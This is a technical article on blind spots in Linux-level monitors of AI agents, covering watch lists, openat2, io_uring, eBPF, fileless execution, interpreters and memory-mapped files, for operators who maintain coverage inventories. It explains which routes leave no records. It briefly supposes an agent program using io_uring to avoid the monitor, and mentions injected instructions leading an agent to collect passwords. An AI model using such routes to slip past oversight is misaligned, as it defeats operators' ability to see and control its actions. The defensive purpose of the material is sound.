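# New system interfaces as blind spots for monitors of AI agents

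## How a monitor with a fixed list comes to miss things

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out on a computer, such as editing files, running programs and sending data over a network. People who operate agents often also run a monitor, which is software that records what the agent does and in some designs stops actions that break a rule. A typical monitor observes a fixed set of channels that its developers chose when they built it. However, new operating system releases occasionally give programs another way to do something they could already do. Unless somebody extends the monitor to cover the new channel, it does not record activity there, and it keeps running without reporting a fault.

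### From the model's text to the kernel

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a language model that does the reasoning, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that manages prompts, tool calls and stored state. The model produces only text, some of which consists of tool calls, structured requests that name a tool and its arguments. The framework, which is ordinary software, reads each request and runs the matching code, often by starting a new process (a running program with its own memory). That process may start others. A monitor therefore has to follow all of these processes, many of which run programs that nobody chose in advance.

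Suppose a user asks an agent to read a configuration file and report one setting. The model emits a tool call with the file's path. The framework either opens the file itself or starts a small utility to do so. Either program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out file, network and process operations. A program requests one of these operations by making a system call, which the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Programs usually do this through a wrapper function from a library, typically glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The wrapper copies the arguments into place and hands control to the kernel.

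Reading a file takes several system calls. The first opens the file. The kernel looks up the path, checks that the process has permission, and returns a number that stands for the open file. Later calls use that number instead of the file's name to read and close the file, so a monitor that missed the opening call may record the reads without being able to tell which file was read.

| Level | What happens | Record it can leave | What the record lacks |
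|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model writes a tool call | Prompt and response, in the application trace | Whether anything ran |
| Framework | The framework runs the tool | Tool name, arguments and result, in the application trace | What the tool's child processes did |
| Process | A utility starts | Program, arguments, parent process | The files the utility opens |
| System call | The utility asks the kernel to open and read the file | The call, its arguments and its result | The user's request |
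| Permission check | The kernel decides whether to allow access | The file and the kind of access | The user's request |

The application trace, the record that the agent's own software writes, covers the first two rows. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a trace with a kernel-level record of the same work. A script started by the agent wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated process on the machine later read it. Langfuse, a tool that collects application traces, recorded the prompts and model calls but none of the process creation or file operations. The kernel-level prototype recorded the file operations but no prompts, and it rebuilt the expected chain of events in all 30 runs for each combination of its two versions and two processor types. The workload was scripted to produce a known chain, so the experiment shows what each tool records and misses, but not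 how often either would catch misbehavior in practice.

### Hooks, and the difference between recording and blocking

A monitor gets its information from hooks, points in the system where its code runs when an event occurs. A hook can sit at the start of a system call, at its return, or deeper in the kernel. The Linux Security Modules framework provides one set of hooks. In *Linux Security Modules*, Smalley, Fraser and Vance describe calls to hook functions at critical points in kernel code, where some functions manage security data and others control access. One hook runs when the kernel checks permission to access a file. Many current monitors attach to hooks through eBPF, a Linux facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel.

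A monitor at a hook can block an operation only if it acts before the operation takes effect. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, requires this of any system meant to control agents, because nobody can recall a sent email or a completed payment. A monitor that only records can wait for the result. Cui and colleagues' prototype records a read or write only after the kernel reports that bytes moved, which keeps failed attempts from appearing as real transfers. But this also means it cannot detect a harmful write until the write is done.

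In both kinds of monitor, code attached to a hook runs only when an operation reaches that hook. If an operation takes a route with no hook, a recording monitor doesn't log it, and a blocking monitor doesn't check it, so the operation goes ahead unless another control stops it.

### Blind spots as a difference between two sets

Let P be the set of interfaces that the platform offers to the agent's code, where an interface is any route by which a program can get the operating system to do something for it. Let W be the watch list, the set of interfaces that the monitor observes. The blind spots are the members of P that are not in W:

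B = P \ W

A monitor has no blind spots when W contains all of P. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's behavior, so a blind spot exists even if no agent has used it yet. A new one can appear even when the monitor's code hasn't changed.

The system calls that open an existing file are a small example. Going by the version numbers in the Linux manual, Linux 5.5 had three of them: open, openat and open_by_handle_at. For a monitor that watches all three, P and W both contain these three calls, and B is empty. Linux 5.6 added openat2, which gives a program more control over how the kernel follows a path. After the update, P has four members, W still has three, and B contains openat2.

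Suppose the agent's tools open 1,000 files a day, and a new version of one tool uses openat2 for 400 of them. The monitor correctly records the other 600 openings. Coverage, the share of operations that appear in the record, is 100 percent for each older call in use and zero for openat2, or 60 percent overall. The monitor cannot calculate the overall figure because it has no count of the openings it missed.

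The monitor reports no error because its three hooks attached and each one works. Four hundred openings through openat2 leave the same log as a day without those openings. A monitor that also records reads might show some that match no recorded opening, but an analyst would only look for them if they already suspected a gap. The removal of an interface is usually easier to notice than growth in P, because a monitor that attaches to a kernel function by name gets an error at startup if the function is gone.

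The openat2 problem occurred in Linux's own audit system, which the kernel uses for security logs. Linux 5.6 introduced openat2 in March 2020. *audit* (Briggs, 2021), a patch sent to the kernel's mailing lists on 17 March 2021, added the call to the classifier that the audit system uses to sort system calls. The addition took only two lines in each of the files for processor families such as powerpc and s390, so the difficulty of the code is unlikely to explain the year's delay. A companion patch created a new type of audit record because, as Briggs explained, the existing one had no room for some of openat2's parameters. Adding a name to W may therefore be only part of the repair, since a monitor can detect a call and still fail to record all its parameters.

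Additions of this kind are routine. The Linux manual lists more than twenty system calls that first appeared between Linux 5.1 and 5.14. Most are unrelated to opening files, and many will never matter to a given monitor, but someone has to check each one to know that.

### Lists of what to watch and lists of what to permit

The monitor in the example reports nothing because it uses a watch list, which covers certain interfaces and lets programs use all others unobserved. A permit list blocks every interface that isn't on it, so a new member of P would be unusable rather than unobserved.

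Seccomp, the Linux filter that permits or denies system calls by number and simple arguments, began as a strict permit list. According to *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023), its original mode blocked every system call except read, write, and the two that end a process and return from a signal handler. That mode therefore blocked openat2 from the day it was released, without any update. The later filter mode accepts custom rules, which can list either the calls to permit or the calls to forbid. A filter that forbids listed calls and allows the rest will let a new call through, just as a watch list would miss it.

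Libraries can cause the same trouble without any change in the kernel. In a 2017 message to the glibc mailing list, *Seccomp implications for glibc wrapper function changes*, a developer reported that a seccomp program had stopped working on systems with glibc 2.26. The wrapper function open() had begun to make the openat system call instead of open, so unchanged application code now sent the kernel a different request. A filter that permits open but omits openat will then block ordinary file access, and users will complain within hours. A filter that forbids only open, or a monitor that watches only open, will let the same access through without causing any failure for users to report.

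With a permit list, any change in a library or kernel can break legitimate programs until someone extends the list. Agents make this worse because they run shells, compilers and downloaded tools that the list's author could not foresee. An operator tired of breakages will tend to permit more than necessary. The list also restricts only what it checks. If a later kernel adds new functions to a permitted system call, a filter that checks only the call's number will permit those too.

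A monitor that only records system calls cannot block them, but it can still use the safer default of logging every call except those its developers have examined and judged uninteresting. A new call then appears in the log as an unfamiliar number. The obvious objection is volume, since an active agent and its child processes make a very large number of system calls.

### Complete mediation

The argument for checking everything is about as old as computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of authorized references. Anderson's panel said the mechanism must be tamper proof, must always run, and must be small enough that developers can assure its analysis and testing are complete.

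Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended the check while most of the operating system was working on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. If the operating system is counted as part of the mechanism, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. The requirement that the check always run also conflicts with the need for complete analysis in modern monitors, because each interface added to W adds code to test.

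Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), named the second requirement complete mediation, a term still in use. In the paper's opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, they require a check on every access to every object, including during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also recommend fail-safe defaults, which means basing access on permission rather than exclusion. Their reason is that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse legitimate access, which users notice, while an error in one that lists exclusions tends to allow access, "a failure which may go unnoticed in normal use".

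Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access control, but their reasoning also applies to a monitor that only records. The failure is then a missing record instead of a missing refusal. Practice has lagged well behind this reasoning. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that complete mediation had "failed to thrive", while least privilege had become a staple of security work.

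What a kernel-level monitor records depends on which hooks it attaches to. Even a monitor that logs every system call can miss operations, because some interfaces, including io_uring, let a program hand work to the kernel without a separate system call for each item. Writers on agent monitoring sometimes speak as if the kernel supplied complete mediation automatically. Errico counts all system calls from monitored processes as covered by a kernel-level monitor, and Zheng and colleagues write that kernel-level monitoring leaves no system action unobserved. These claims describe what monitoring from the kernel makes possible, and a particular monitor may record less. Cui and colleagues are more careful, and list io_uring and memory-mapped files as outside what their prototype observes.

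### Blind spots and the semantic gap

Cui and colleagues list a separate limitation. Their prototype records which process touched which file, but it cannot show why because it has no access to the prompts. Zheng and colleagues call this the semantic gap, the distance between an agent's high-level intent and its low-level actions. In the configuration example, a monitor might correctly record that a utility opened the file and read 2,000 bytes. The entry would be the same whether the user had asked for the setting or malicious instructions on a web page had led the agent to collect passwords.

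A blind spot leaves no record of the operation, while a semantic gap leaves a record without the context needed to interpret it. After ruling out lost events and retention limits, an investigator can often tell which one applies by searching the monitor's log for an operation that other evidence shows took place. Closing a blind spot requires monitoring an additional interface or removing the agent's access to it. Narrowing a semantic gap requires joining system records to the application trace. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) says the joined record should contain the agent's observation, its proposed action, the policy decision, the tool that ran and the result.

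Joining two records cannot reveal an operation that is missing from both. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most in connecting the two sides. Its tool labels each exchange with the model and carries the label to the processes, files and network connections that follow from it. The tool passes labels on when its probes run, and those probes are attached to a chosen set of system calls for starting processes, opening and writing files, and using the network. An operation that reaches the kernel outside that set passes on no label, so the chain back to the user's request can break there.

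## Listing the interfaces: io_uring

Comparing a watch list with what the platform offers requires an inventory, with one entry for each interface that the agent's code could use. An entry for an ordinary system call such as openat2 takes a few lines. Io_uring, the Linux interface that passes input and output requests through shared memory, takes more work because its three system calls give access to dozens of operations.

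### The performance problem

Jens Axboe, a kernel developer then at Facebook, built io_uring. *Faster IO through io_uring* (Axboe, 2019) dates the first posting of the code to 8 January 2019 and its merge into the main kernel source to 8 March. io_uring reached users with Linux 5.1 in May 2019, according to *The rapid growth of io_uring* (Corbet, 2020).

An ordinary read makes the program wait until the kernel returns the data. A database serving thousands of clients needs to start many reads at once and collect the results later. Linux already had a facility for this, AIO, but few programs could use it well. According to Oracle's *An introduction to the io_uring asynchronous IO framework*, AIO worked only for direct transfers that skip the kernel's file cache, and it could still make the program wait. Each operation also took at least two system calls, one to submit the request and one to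 wait for its completion.

System calls take time because the processor has to switch from the program to the kernel and back. According to *io_uring(7)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual, the workarounds for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws, made system calls slower on affected hardware. The delay is negligible for a text editor but matters for a storage server that makes a million calls a second. Axboe reported that io_uring raised the throughput of an internal Facebook cache from 1.7 million to 2.3 million queries a second, a gain of about 35 percent.

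io_uring gets much of that speed by avoiding the system calls that many monitors rely on. Because the missing records result from this design, later kernel releases are unlikely to restore them.

### How a request reaches the kernel

*What's new with io_uring* (Axboe, 2022) describes three system calls. A program first calls io_uring_setup. The kernel creates an io_uring instance, usually called a ring, and returns a number that identifies it, as it does for an open file. The program then maps two queues, which it shares with the kernel, into its own memory. The submission queue holds requests and the completion queue holds results.

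To read from an open file, the program fills in an entry in the submission queue. The entry contains a code for the operation, the file's number, the position to read from, the amount of data to read, the memory address where the kernel should put the data, and a label chosen by the program. The program can add more entries, then make one io_uring_enter call to tell the kernel how many are waiting.

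The kernel takes the entries from the queue and processes them. For each one, it normally adds a result to the completion queue. The result contains the program's label and the value that the equivalent system call would have returned, such as the number of bytes read. Requests can finish in any order, so the program uses the labels to match results to requests. It can read the results from shared memory without entering the kernel again.

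The remaining call, io_uring_register, does preparatory work, such as registering files that the program will use often. A request can then refer to a registered file by its position in the ring's own table instead of by its ordinary file descriptor.

Io_uring also has a polling mode, in which a kernel thread watches the submission queue and collects new entries as they arrive. A program in this mode can submit requests and collect results "without doing a single system call", according to *io_uring_setup(2)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual. If the thread finds no work for a set time, it sleeps until the program wakes it with io_uring_enter. Polling required elevated privileges up to Linux 5.11, but ordinary users have been able to use it since 5.12, according to Debian's *io_uring_sqpoll.7*.

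### What a system-call log contains for 1,000 reads

Suppose a program has opened a file and reads it in 1,000 pieces on a machine that logs every system call. The log's contents depend heavily on how the program submits the reads.

| Method | read calls | io_uring_enter calls | Information about the reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system calls | 1,000 | 0 | File number, size requested and bytes returned, for each read |
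| io_uring, one request at a time | 0 | 1,000 | Ring number and a count of 1, each time |
| io_uring, batches of 100 | 0 | 10 | Ring number and a count of 100, each time |
| io_uring, polling mode | 0 | 0 while the kernel thread stays awake | None |

In each io_uring case, the log also contains one io_uring_setup call and usually two calls that map the queues into memory. A reader of the log can therefore tell that the program created a ring, even in polling mode.

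In the batched case, an analyst can add up the counts in the log and learn that the program submitted 1,000 requests, but can't tell whether they were reads, writes or something else, or which file they concerned. Those details are in the submission queue, not in the arguments of io_uring_enter. Axboe (2026) acknowledges in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* that filters that inspect system calls have the same problem. Adding io_uring_enter to the watch list therefore covers none of the reads themselves.

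The number of calls is also a poor guide to the amount of work. *uringscope* (Chowdhury, 2026), which presents a tool for tracing io_uring requests, reports measurements at both extremes. A test that kept only one request outstanding made 28.6 million io_uring_enter calls, averaging one request per call. A test in polling mode carried out 1.46 million operations a second, and the tool observed no io_uring_enter calls.

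Chowdhury also measured strace, a common tool that prints the system calls a program makes. It reduced throughput by 93 to 97 percent in most of the tests but by only 0.2 percent in polling mode, where it had no calls to intercept. Someone comparing monitors by performance could mistake the 0.2 percent for efficiency, so a very low overhead on a busy machine is worth checking against the number of events recorded.

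### The kernel still has the information

The kernel must have a file's identity to read it, so everything missing from the log exists inside the kernel when it carries out the request. Corbet notes that programs need no special privilege to use io_uring because the kernel checks permissions for the actual operations. An open request made through io_uring uses the same internal function as an ordinary open and reaches the same LSM hook. A program that lacks permission to open a file with openat will therefore also be refused through io_uring, unless the kernel has a bug.

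A monitor therefore misses the individual requests if it observes at the system-call boundary, but it can record them from a suitable point deeper in the kernel. Chowdhury counts roughly eighteen tracepoints (markers in kernel code that tools can attach to) from submission to completion. The audit system can also record individual operations, though the kernel exempts some. It uses a record type that Paul Moore proposed on the linux-audit mailing list in 2021.

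Collecting these events still leaves some work for the monitor's developers, and the inventory should note three details that can lead to wrong or incomplete records:

- **The thread.** In polling mode the kernel thread submits the requests, and slow operations may run on separate worker threads. The thread named in an event may therefore be one that the application's own code never started. Chowdhury's tool deals with this by recording who created each ring and attributing requests to that owner.
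- **The credentials.** According to the Linux Programmer's Manual's *io_uring_enter(2)*, a request can use credentials that the program registered with the ring earlier. By default it uses those of the task that submitted it. A monitor that looks up the user from the process alone could name the wrong one.
- **The file.** Since Linux 5.15, a program can open a file directly into the ring's own table, where ordinary system calls cannot use it. A monitor that translates file numbers into names by following ordinary opens will have no name for it.

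### From 8 operations to 65

Io_uring began as a way to read and write files and now covers much of what programs use the kernel for. The header file that defines the interface dates from 2019, when io_uring was added to the Linux kernel, and the version for 6.17 contains 63 operations. The operation counts below for the first three versions come from Corbet's list, and the count for 5.12 comes from Bootlin's copy of the kernel source.

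| Linux version | Release | Operations | Examples of additions since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | May 2019 | 8 | Reading and writing open files |
| 5.4 | November 2019 | 12 | Sending and receiving network messages |
| 5.6 | March 2020 | 30 | Opening files, connecting to other machines |
| 5.12 | April 2021 | 37 | Renaming and deleting files |
| 6.17 | September 2025 | 63 | Creating directories, links, sockets and pipes |

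A later copy of the Linux kernel header, stored in April 2026, has 65. The two newcomers are larger-format versions of existing operations.

In May 2019, a program using io_uring still had to open each file with an ordinary system call. A monitor that records which files an agent opens would have recorded each file's name and missed only the reads and writes that followed, so a reviewer could reasonably have given io_uring a low priority. That assessment became wrong ten months later, when Linux 5.6 let programs open files through io_uring as well. The reviewer could not have spotted the change by checking the list of system calls, because the new operations used the same three calls as before.

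io_uring gained network operations in stages. Linux 5.5 let a program connect to another machine through io_uring, but the program still needed an ordinary system call to create the socket, the endpoint for the connection. Linux 5.19 added socket creation, and 6.11 added the operations a server needs to claim an address and listen for connections. When io_uring became a problem for a monitor therefore depends on which events the monitor records. One that recorded only outgoing connections would have lost some coverage at 5.5, and one that recorded only socket creation would have lost some at 5.19.

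Counting operations also understates io_uring's growth. Corbet described an attempt to add support for ioctl, a general-purpose system call for device-specific commands, which other developers rejected over reliability and security concerns. Axboe then outlined a way to support particular commands case by case. Linux 5.19 introduced one operation, similar to ioctl, that carries commands specific to the kind of file. It counts as a single operation, but what it can do depends on which parts of the kernel accept commands through it. Existing operations have also gained options, such as opening files into the ring's own table.

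Several operations only set timers, cancel earlier requests or do nothing. A reviewer can set these aside quickly and concentrate on operations that name a file, move data, change a file's attributes or open a network connection. It is also useful to record that none of the 65 operations starts a new program, so a monitor can still detect new programs by watching the ordinary calls that start them. This too could change in a later release.

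The pace was fastest at the start, with 22 operations added in the first ten months and 33 in the following five and a half years. That is slow enough to review the additions at each kernel upgrade. In September 2020 Stefano Garzarella added a permit list for individual rings. According to the commit message, preserved in a copy of the kernel's history (Evolution X, 2020), the aim was to keep new features from accidentally becoming available to an existing application on a newer kernel. Where io_uring is unrestricted, somebody has to compare the old and new lists of operations.

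### Legitimate users

Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, reviewed the original proposal and predicted another failed interface "that absolutely nobody will use". By September 2019, Axboe could name adopters including the database Postgres, the storage systems Ceph and RocksDB, and libuv, the input and output library that Node.js is built on. Chowdhury describes the main users in 2026 as a small group of databases, storage engines and software frameworks built around io_uring.

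An agent can easily run one of these programs for ordinary reasons. A coding agent might start a database to test a change, and the database might be configured to use io_uring. The user didn't ask for io_uring, and it might not appear in the tool call that started the database.

Creating a ring is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, although how weak depends on the environment. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agent sessions. In 200 of them, a database or similar tool uses io_uring for speed, and in 2 others, a program uses it to avoid the monitor. An alert on every new ring would flag 202 sessions, and about 1 percent of the alerts would be correct. If none of the operator's approved software used io_uring, the same rule would flag only the 2 sessions in which a program was avoiding the monitor.

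The second situation is common in containers, since Docker's default seccomp profile blocks the io_uring calls. A program that tries to create a ring there leaves a failed call in the log. Even that call may be innocent, because software often tests whether a feature is available and falls back to ordinary system calls if it isn't. An investigator would want to know which program made the call and whether it normally does so.

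### The inventory entry

An entry has to be short enough that people will keep it up to date. Five fields are sufficient for most interfaces. The purpose field shows what activity could go unrecorded. The default availability field should describe the machines the agents run on, because a general statement about Linux may be wrong for a particular container. The records produced field should separate what the kernel can supply from what the monitor collects. Otherwise, a reader may assume that an available record is also stored.

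The owner should be a named person with the authority to change the monitor or restrict the interface. The review date needs a kernel version beside it, since even a recent review may be out of date if the machines have moved to a newer kernel. Recording the number of io_uring operations also gives the next reviewer a quick first check. A public disclosure, such as the one in 2025 that drew wide attention to monitors' blind spots around io_uring, is a reason to review the entry early.

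The example below is for an imagined operator that runs agents in Docker containers with the default profile.

| Field | Entry for io_uring |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Passes file, network and other requests to the kernel through shared memory |
| Default availability | Open to ordinary programs on the host; Docker's default profile blocks it in agent containers |
| Records produced | Kernel can supply: ring creation, batch counts outside polling mode, and individual operations through tracepoints and audit records. Monitor collects: ring creation only |
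| Owner | Named engineer responsible for the agent container image |
| Date last reviewed | 1 December 2026, with the host's kernel version and its number of io_uring operations |

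## Listing the interfaces: eBPF, programs run from memory and mapped files

io_uring causes trouble for monitors that expect one system call for each operation. Monitors also depend on other expectations. Some treat a program's system calls as a full account of what it does, some judge a program by its file on disk, and some count read calls to measure how much a program has read. eBPF, fileless execution and memory-mapped files each break one of these expectations, so each needs an entry in the inventory, with the same five fields as io_uring.

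### How an eBPF program gets into the kernel

eBPF lets an administrator add behavior to a running kernel without rebuilding it. It arrived in Linux 3.18 in December 2014, according to Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*. A developer writes a small program, usually in C, and a compiler turns it into bytecode, instructions for a simple virtual machine. A loader submits the bytecode through the bpf() system call. The kernel's verifier then examines the program and either rejects it or passes it on to a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates it into the processor's own instructions. The loader can now attach the program to a hook, such as a system call, a tracepoint or the entry to a kernel function, and the kernel runs it every time that event occurs.

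The verifier checks a program without running it. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps. The first checks the program's structure for faults such as instructions that could never run. The second follows the possible paths from the first instruction, tracking what each register and each position in the program's stack memory could contain. The verifier rejects a program that reads a register that nothing has written to, or that reads part of a network packet without first checking that the packet is long enough. The number of paths can grow exponentially, so the verifier skips a path when it has already accepted an equivalent state at the same point. It also rejects any program that would take too many steps to examine.

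These checks protect the kernel, but they don't establish that the program does what the operator wants. Gbadamosi and colleagues give the example of a program that drops all incoming UDP traffic over IPv4, which would stop most domain name lookups on many machines. The verifier accepts this program because it stays within the packet's memory and always finishes. An operator therefore can't infer who loaded a program, or why, from the fact that it passed verification.

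### A study of 2,766 eBPF defects

The verifier also covers only part of what can go wrong. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, September 2026) collected 11,388 records from 2016 to 2025 from kernel commits that fix bugs, public vulnerability entries, and reports from syzbot, a service that continuously tests the kernel with generated inputs. Removing irrelevant records and merging those that pointed to the same fix left 2,766 cases, of which 2,439 came from kernel commits, 197 from vulnerability entries and 130 from syzbot. A manual check of 600 retained records found 96.7 percent of them correct.

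The team then manually examined the causes of 642 cases from weakness types with at least 100 cases each. These types make up 84.7 percent of the data.

| Where the failure occurred | Cases | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime (the program's execution and the kernel functions it uses) | 420 | 65.4% |
| Verifier | 114 | 17.8% |
| JIT compiler | 54 | 8.4% |
| Supporting tools outside the kernel | 43 | 6.7% |
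| Mismatch between components | 11 | 1.7% |

Fixing every mistake in the verifier would have eliminated fewer than one in five of these cases. The largest group, 135 cases, was concurrency errors, in which activities running at the same time interfere with each other. Another 100 were flaws elsewhere in the kernel that eBPF made reachable.

The shares are approximate. The researchers took at least 50 cases from each group, which gives the smaller groups extra weight, and the paper's two breakdowns of the full data give different counts for the runtime, 1,851 and 1,577, though each is at least two-thirds of its own total. A more important limit for an operator is that 88 percent of the cases come from bug fixes, and a fix doesn't show that anyone could have exploited the bug. The study also doesn't compare eBPF with other parts of the kernel, so the total of 2,766 cases can't show that eBPF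 is more dangerous than, say, the file systems.

Chen and colleagues also ran Syzkaller, the testing tool behind syzbot, on Linux 5.10 for 72 hours, executing about 140 million test programs and reaching 47 percent of the main verifier file. It found three kinds of crash, all in the ring buffer, a structure that eBPF programs use to pass data out of the kernel. The researchers' data contain 514 cases for that kernel version. A clean result from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that a kernel's eBPF code is sound.

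### Who may load a program

An operator can't fix most of these defects but can limit which processes can reach them. Linux divides the powers of the root user into capabilities, which an administrator can grant separately. Loading most kinds of eBPF program used to require CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a capability so broad that the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)* compares it to root. In 2020, Linux 5.8 added two narrower capabilities. CAP_BPF covers privileged eBPF operations in general, and CAP_PERFMON lets its holder attach programs to tracepoints, as Corbet (2020) explained in *A crop of new capabilities*.

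The message for the Linux kernel commit that added CAP_BPF describes that capability as harmless on its own and CAP_PERFMON as the least secure, because it gives access to kernel memory. The message also warns against installing common tracing tools with both capabilities, because ordinary users could then use the tools to read kernel secrets. CAP_SYS_ADMIN still includes the powers of both, so a reviewer has to look for all three in an agent's container.

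For years, users with no capabilities could also load a few types of program, such as filters for network sockets. An administrator could forbid this with the setting unprivileged_bpf_disabled, but it was off by default. In May 2021, Borkmann (2021) proposed a build option that starts the setting at 2, which denies access but lets an administrator restore it. The value 1 also denies access, but only a reboot can undo it. An Ubuntu patch set from the same month, *set unprivileged_bpf_disabled sysctl default to 2*, turned the option on in the distribution's development kernel.

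The main kernel followed in Linux 5.16. *bpf* (Gupta, 2021), the patch that changed the default, cites side-channel attacks on speculative execution, such as Spectre, as the reason. According to Gupta, many distributions were already denying access.

A machine's value can differ from the default, so the inventory should record the actual value. For a host that runs agents, 1 is the safer choice if no approved software needs unprivileged eBPF. Neither value restricts a process that holds CAP_BPF or CAP_SYS_ADMIN, so an agent running as full root on the host could still load eBPF programs.

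### eBPF as part of the monitor and as something to monitor

Many monitors need this access themselves because they are built from eBPF programs. Since 2020, such programs have also been able to attach to LSM hooks and block operations. The interface that loads a monitor into the kernel can therefore also load other code that runs beside it.

A log of system calls contains the bpf() calls that load and attach a program, but not the program's later runs, which the kernel starts itself when events occur. A monitor should therefore record an eBPF program when it loads. The record should include the process that loaded it, the type of program and the hook. A machine set up for agents usually has only a few legitimate loaders, so an unfamiliar one is worth investigating. A monitor that starts late also needs the kernel's list of loaded programs, because it missed the earlier bpf() calls.

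The monitor's own programs can disappear too. Gbadamosi and colleagues explain that the kernel discards an eBPF object once nothing refers to it. A loader can prevent this by pinning the object, which gives it an entry in a special file system that remains after the loader exits. If a monitor's ordinary process crashes, its hooks may disappear unless it has pinned its programs. Pinned hooks keep running, but nothing may be left to collect their output. An operator therefore has to check both that the hooks are attached and that a process is reading their output.

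Deliberate interference is a harder problem. At a Linux developers' summit in 2026, Christian Brauner asked for a way to stop anyone from removing such security programs or tampering with their private data, as LWN reported in *Securing BPF LSMs against tampering*. Brauner wants this for systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems. The request suggests that a monitor built on eBPF isn't yet guaranteed protection from removal or tampering.

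*Reintroduce Hornet LSM* (Boscaccy, 2026) proposes a safeguard based on signatures, a module that checks whether each eBPF program is authorized and unmodified. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Hornet only reports a verdict, such as unsigned or bad signature, and leaves it to other security modules to reject programs. In a May 2026 exchange about *Signed BPF + IPE Policies* (Starovoitov, 2026), the eBPF maintainer Alexei Starovoitov called the merged code "buggy" and "insecure" and denied that Boscaccy had fixed a flaw found in review. Operators would need to check whether their kernel includes Hornet before relying on it. Even a working signature check would show only who approved a program and that nobody had altered it since.

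### Programs with no file on disk

Many security tools check a program through its file, either by comparing the file's path with a list of approved locations or by relying on an earlier disk scan. In fileless execution, the program is held in memory and has no ordinary file. On Linux, the memfd_create call makes a memory file, which behaves like a file but has no place in the directory tree. The program that creates it can name it, but the name is only a label. A path rule therefore has no location to compare, and a disk scan has nothing to examine before the program starts or after it ends.

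A monitor can still detect the program starting. One system call creates the memory file and another starts the program, so a monitor that watches both can record the time, the process and its parent. It won't have the program's contents unless it copies them from memory while they exist.

There are good reasons to run programs this way. Verkamp and Xu, in *Introduction of non-executable mfd*, give the example of runc, a tool that starts containers. It copies a program into a memory file, seals the copy against changes and runs it. An operator that keeps agents in containers might therefore see fileless execution whenever a container starts, and alerting on every case would mostly flag the operator's own infrastructure.

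Memory files were originally always executable. This was a problem for systems such as ChromeOS, where every program is supposed to come from a verified part of the disk. The kernel now lets a program ask for an executable or a non-executable memory file when it creates one. A setting called vm.memfd_noexec controls what happens next:

- At 0, a program that doesn't specify gets an executable file, as before.
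- At 1, a program that doesn't specify gets a non-executable file, but a program that asks for an executable one still gets it.
- At 2, the kernel refuses requests for executable memory files.

The value 1 thus changes the default but leaves the interface open. It also makes the record more informative, because a program that needs an executable file must request one in the call's arguments, where a monitor can see it.

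The sources disagree about what the kernel does at setting 2 when a program doesn't specify whether the file should be executable. Verkamp and Xu describe the kernel as refusing the request, but according to the commit message for the Linux kernel's *mm/memfd* documentation, it gives the program a non-executable file. The program can't run code from the file either way, but a refusal is more likely to break older software. According to the commit message, some older applications will break at 1 or 2, and systems that need them should use 0.

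An operator can set the value separately for each process namespace, a group of processes with its own process IDs. A container usually has its own namespace. A new namespace inherits its parent's value, and the kernel applies the strictest value among the current namespace and its ancestors. An operator could leave the host at 0 and use 2 for agent containers, after testing that the containers still start.

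### Code that an interpreter runs

The memory-file setting does not affect scripts. When an agent runs a Python script, the kernel starts the Python interpreter, normally an approved file on disk, and the interpreter reads the script as data. It needs permission to read the script but not to execute it, and Landlock, a facility that lets processes restrict their own access, treats these as separate rights. If the code is passed as an argument or through the interpreter's input, there may be no script file at all. Coding agents often run code this way, for instance when they use three lines of Python to count the rows in a table.

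Linux 6.14 added a way for interpreters to check whether a script is allowed to execute. Linus Torvalds merged it in January 2025, according to the *History log* of its documentation file. Before running a script, the interpreter opens it and passes the open file to the execveat system call with a special flag. The kernel reports whether it would allow the file to execute, without running it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* recommends passing the open file instead of its path, since someone could otherwise replace the file after the check and before the interpreter reads it.

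Two process settings, SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE and SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE, determine what the interpreter should do with the answer.

| Restrict files | Deny interactive | Script files | Commands typed in or passed as arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run (the default) | Run |
| On | Off | Run only if the kernel would allow execution | Run |
| Off | On | Run | Refuse |
| On | On | Run only if the kernel would allow execution | Refuse |

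An interpreter should make the check even when both settings are off, so that administrators can see the requests in the audit log before enforcing anything. The check is useful to a monitor because it lets the kernel report the reading of a script as an attempt to run code. According to Salaün (2024), in *security*, a process can switch the settings on without special privileges, and its child processes inherit them. The software that launches an agent could therefore apply them to all the agent's tools. Each setting has a lock, which the documentation recommends using everywhere except in tests.

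The check works only if the interpreter requests it from the kernel and acts on the result. Older interpreters do neither, whatever the settings are, so the inventory entry should list which interpreters in the agent's image support the check. Refusing code passed as arguments would stop many coding agents from doing their normal work, so most of their operators will probably have to restrict only files, which leaves short snippets unchecked. The check doesn't examine what a script does, so a harmful script passes if the system's rules allow its file to execute.

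### Reading through mapped memory

When a program makes an ordinary read call, the kernel copies data from a file into the program's memory. A program can instead have the kernel map the file, which makes its contents appear at a range of memory addresses. The program then reads the file with the same processor instructions it uses for any other memory. Databases use mapping to look up scattered records quickly, and nearly every program on a Linux system maps its shared libraries when it starts.

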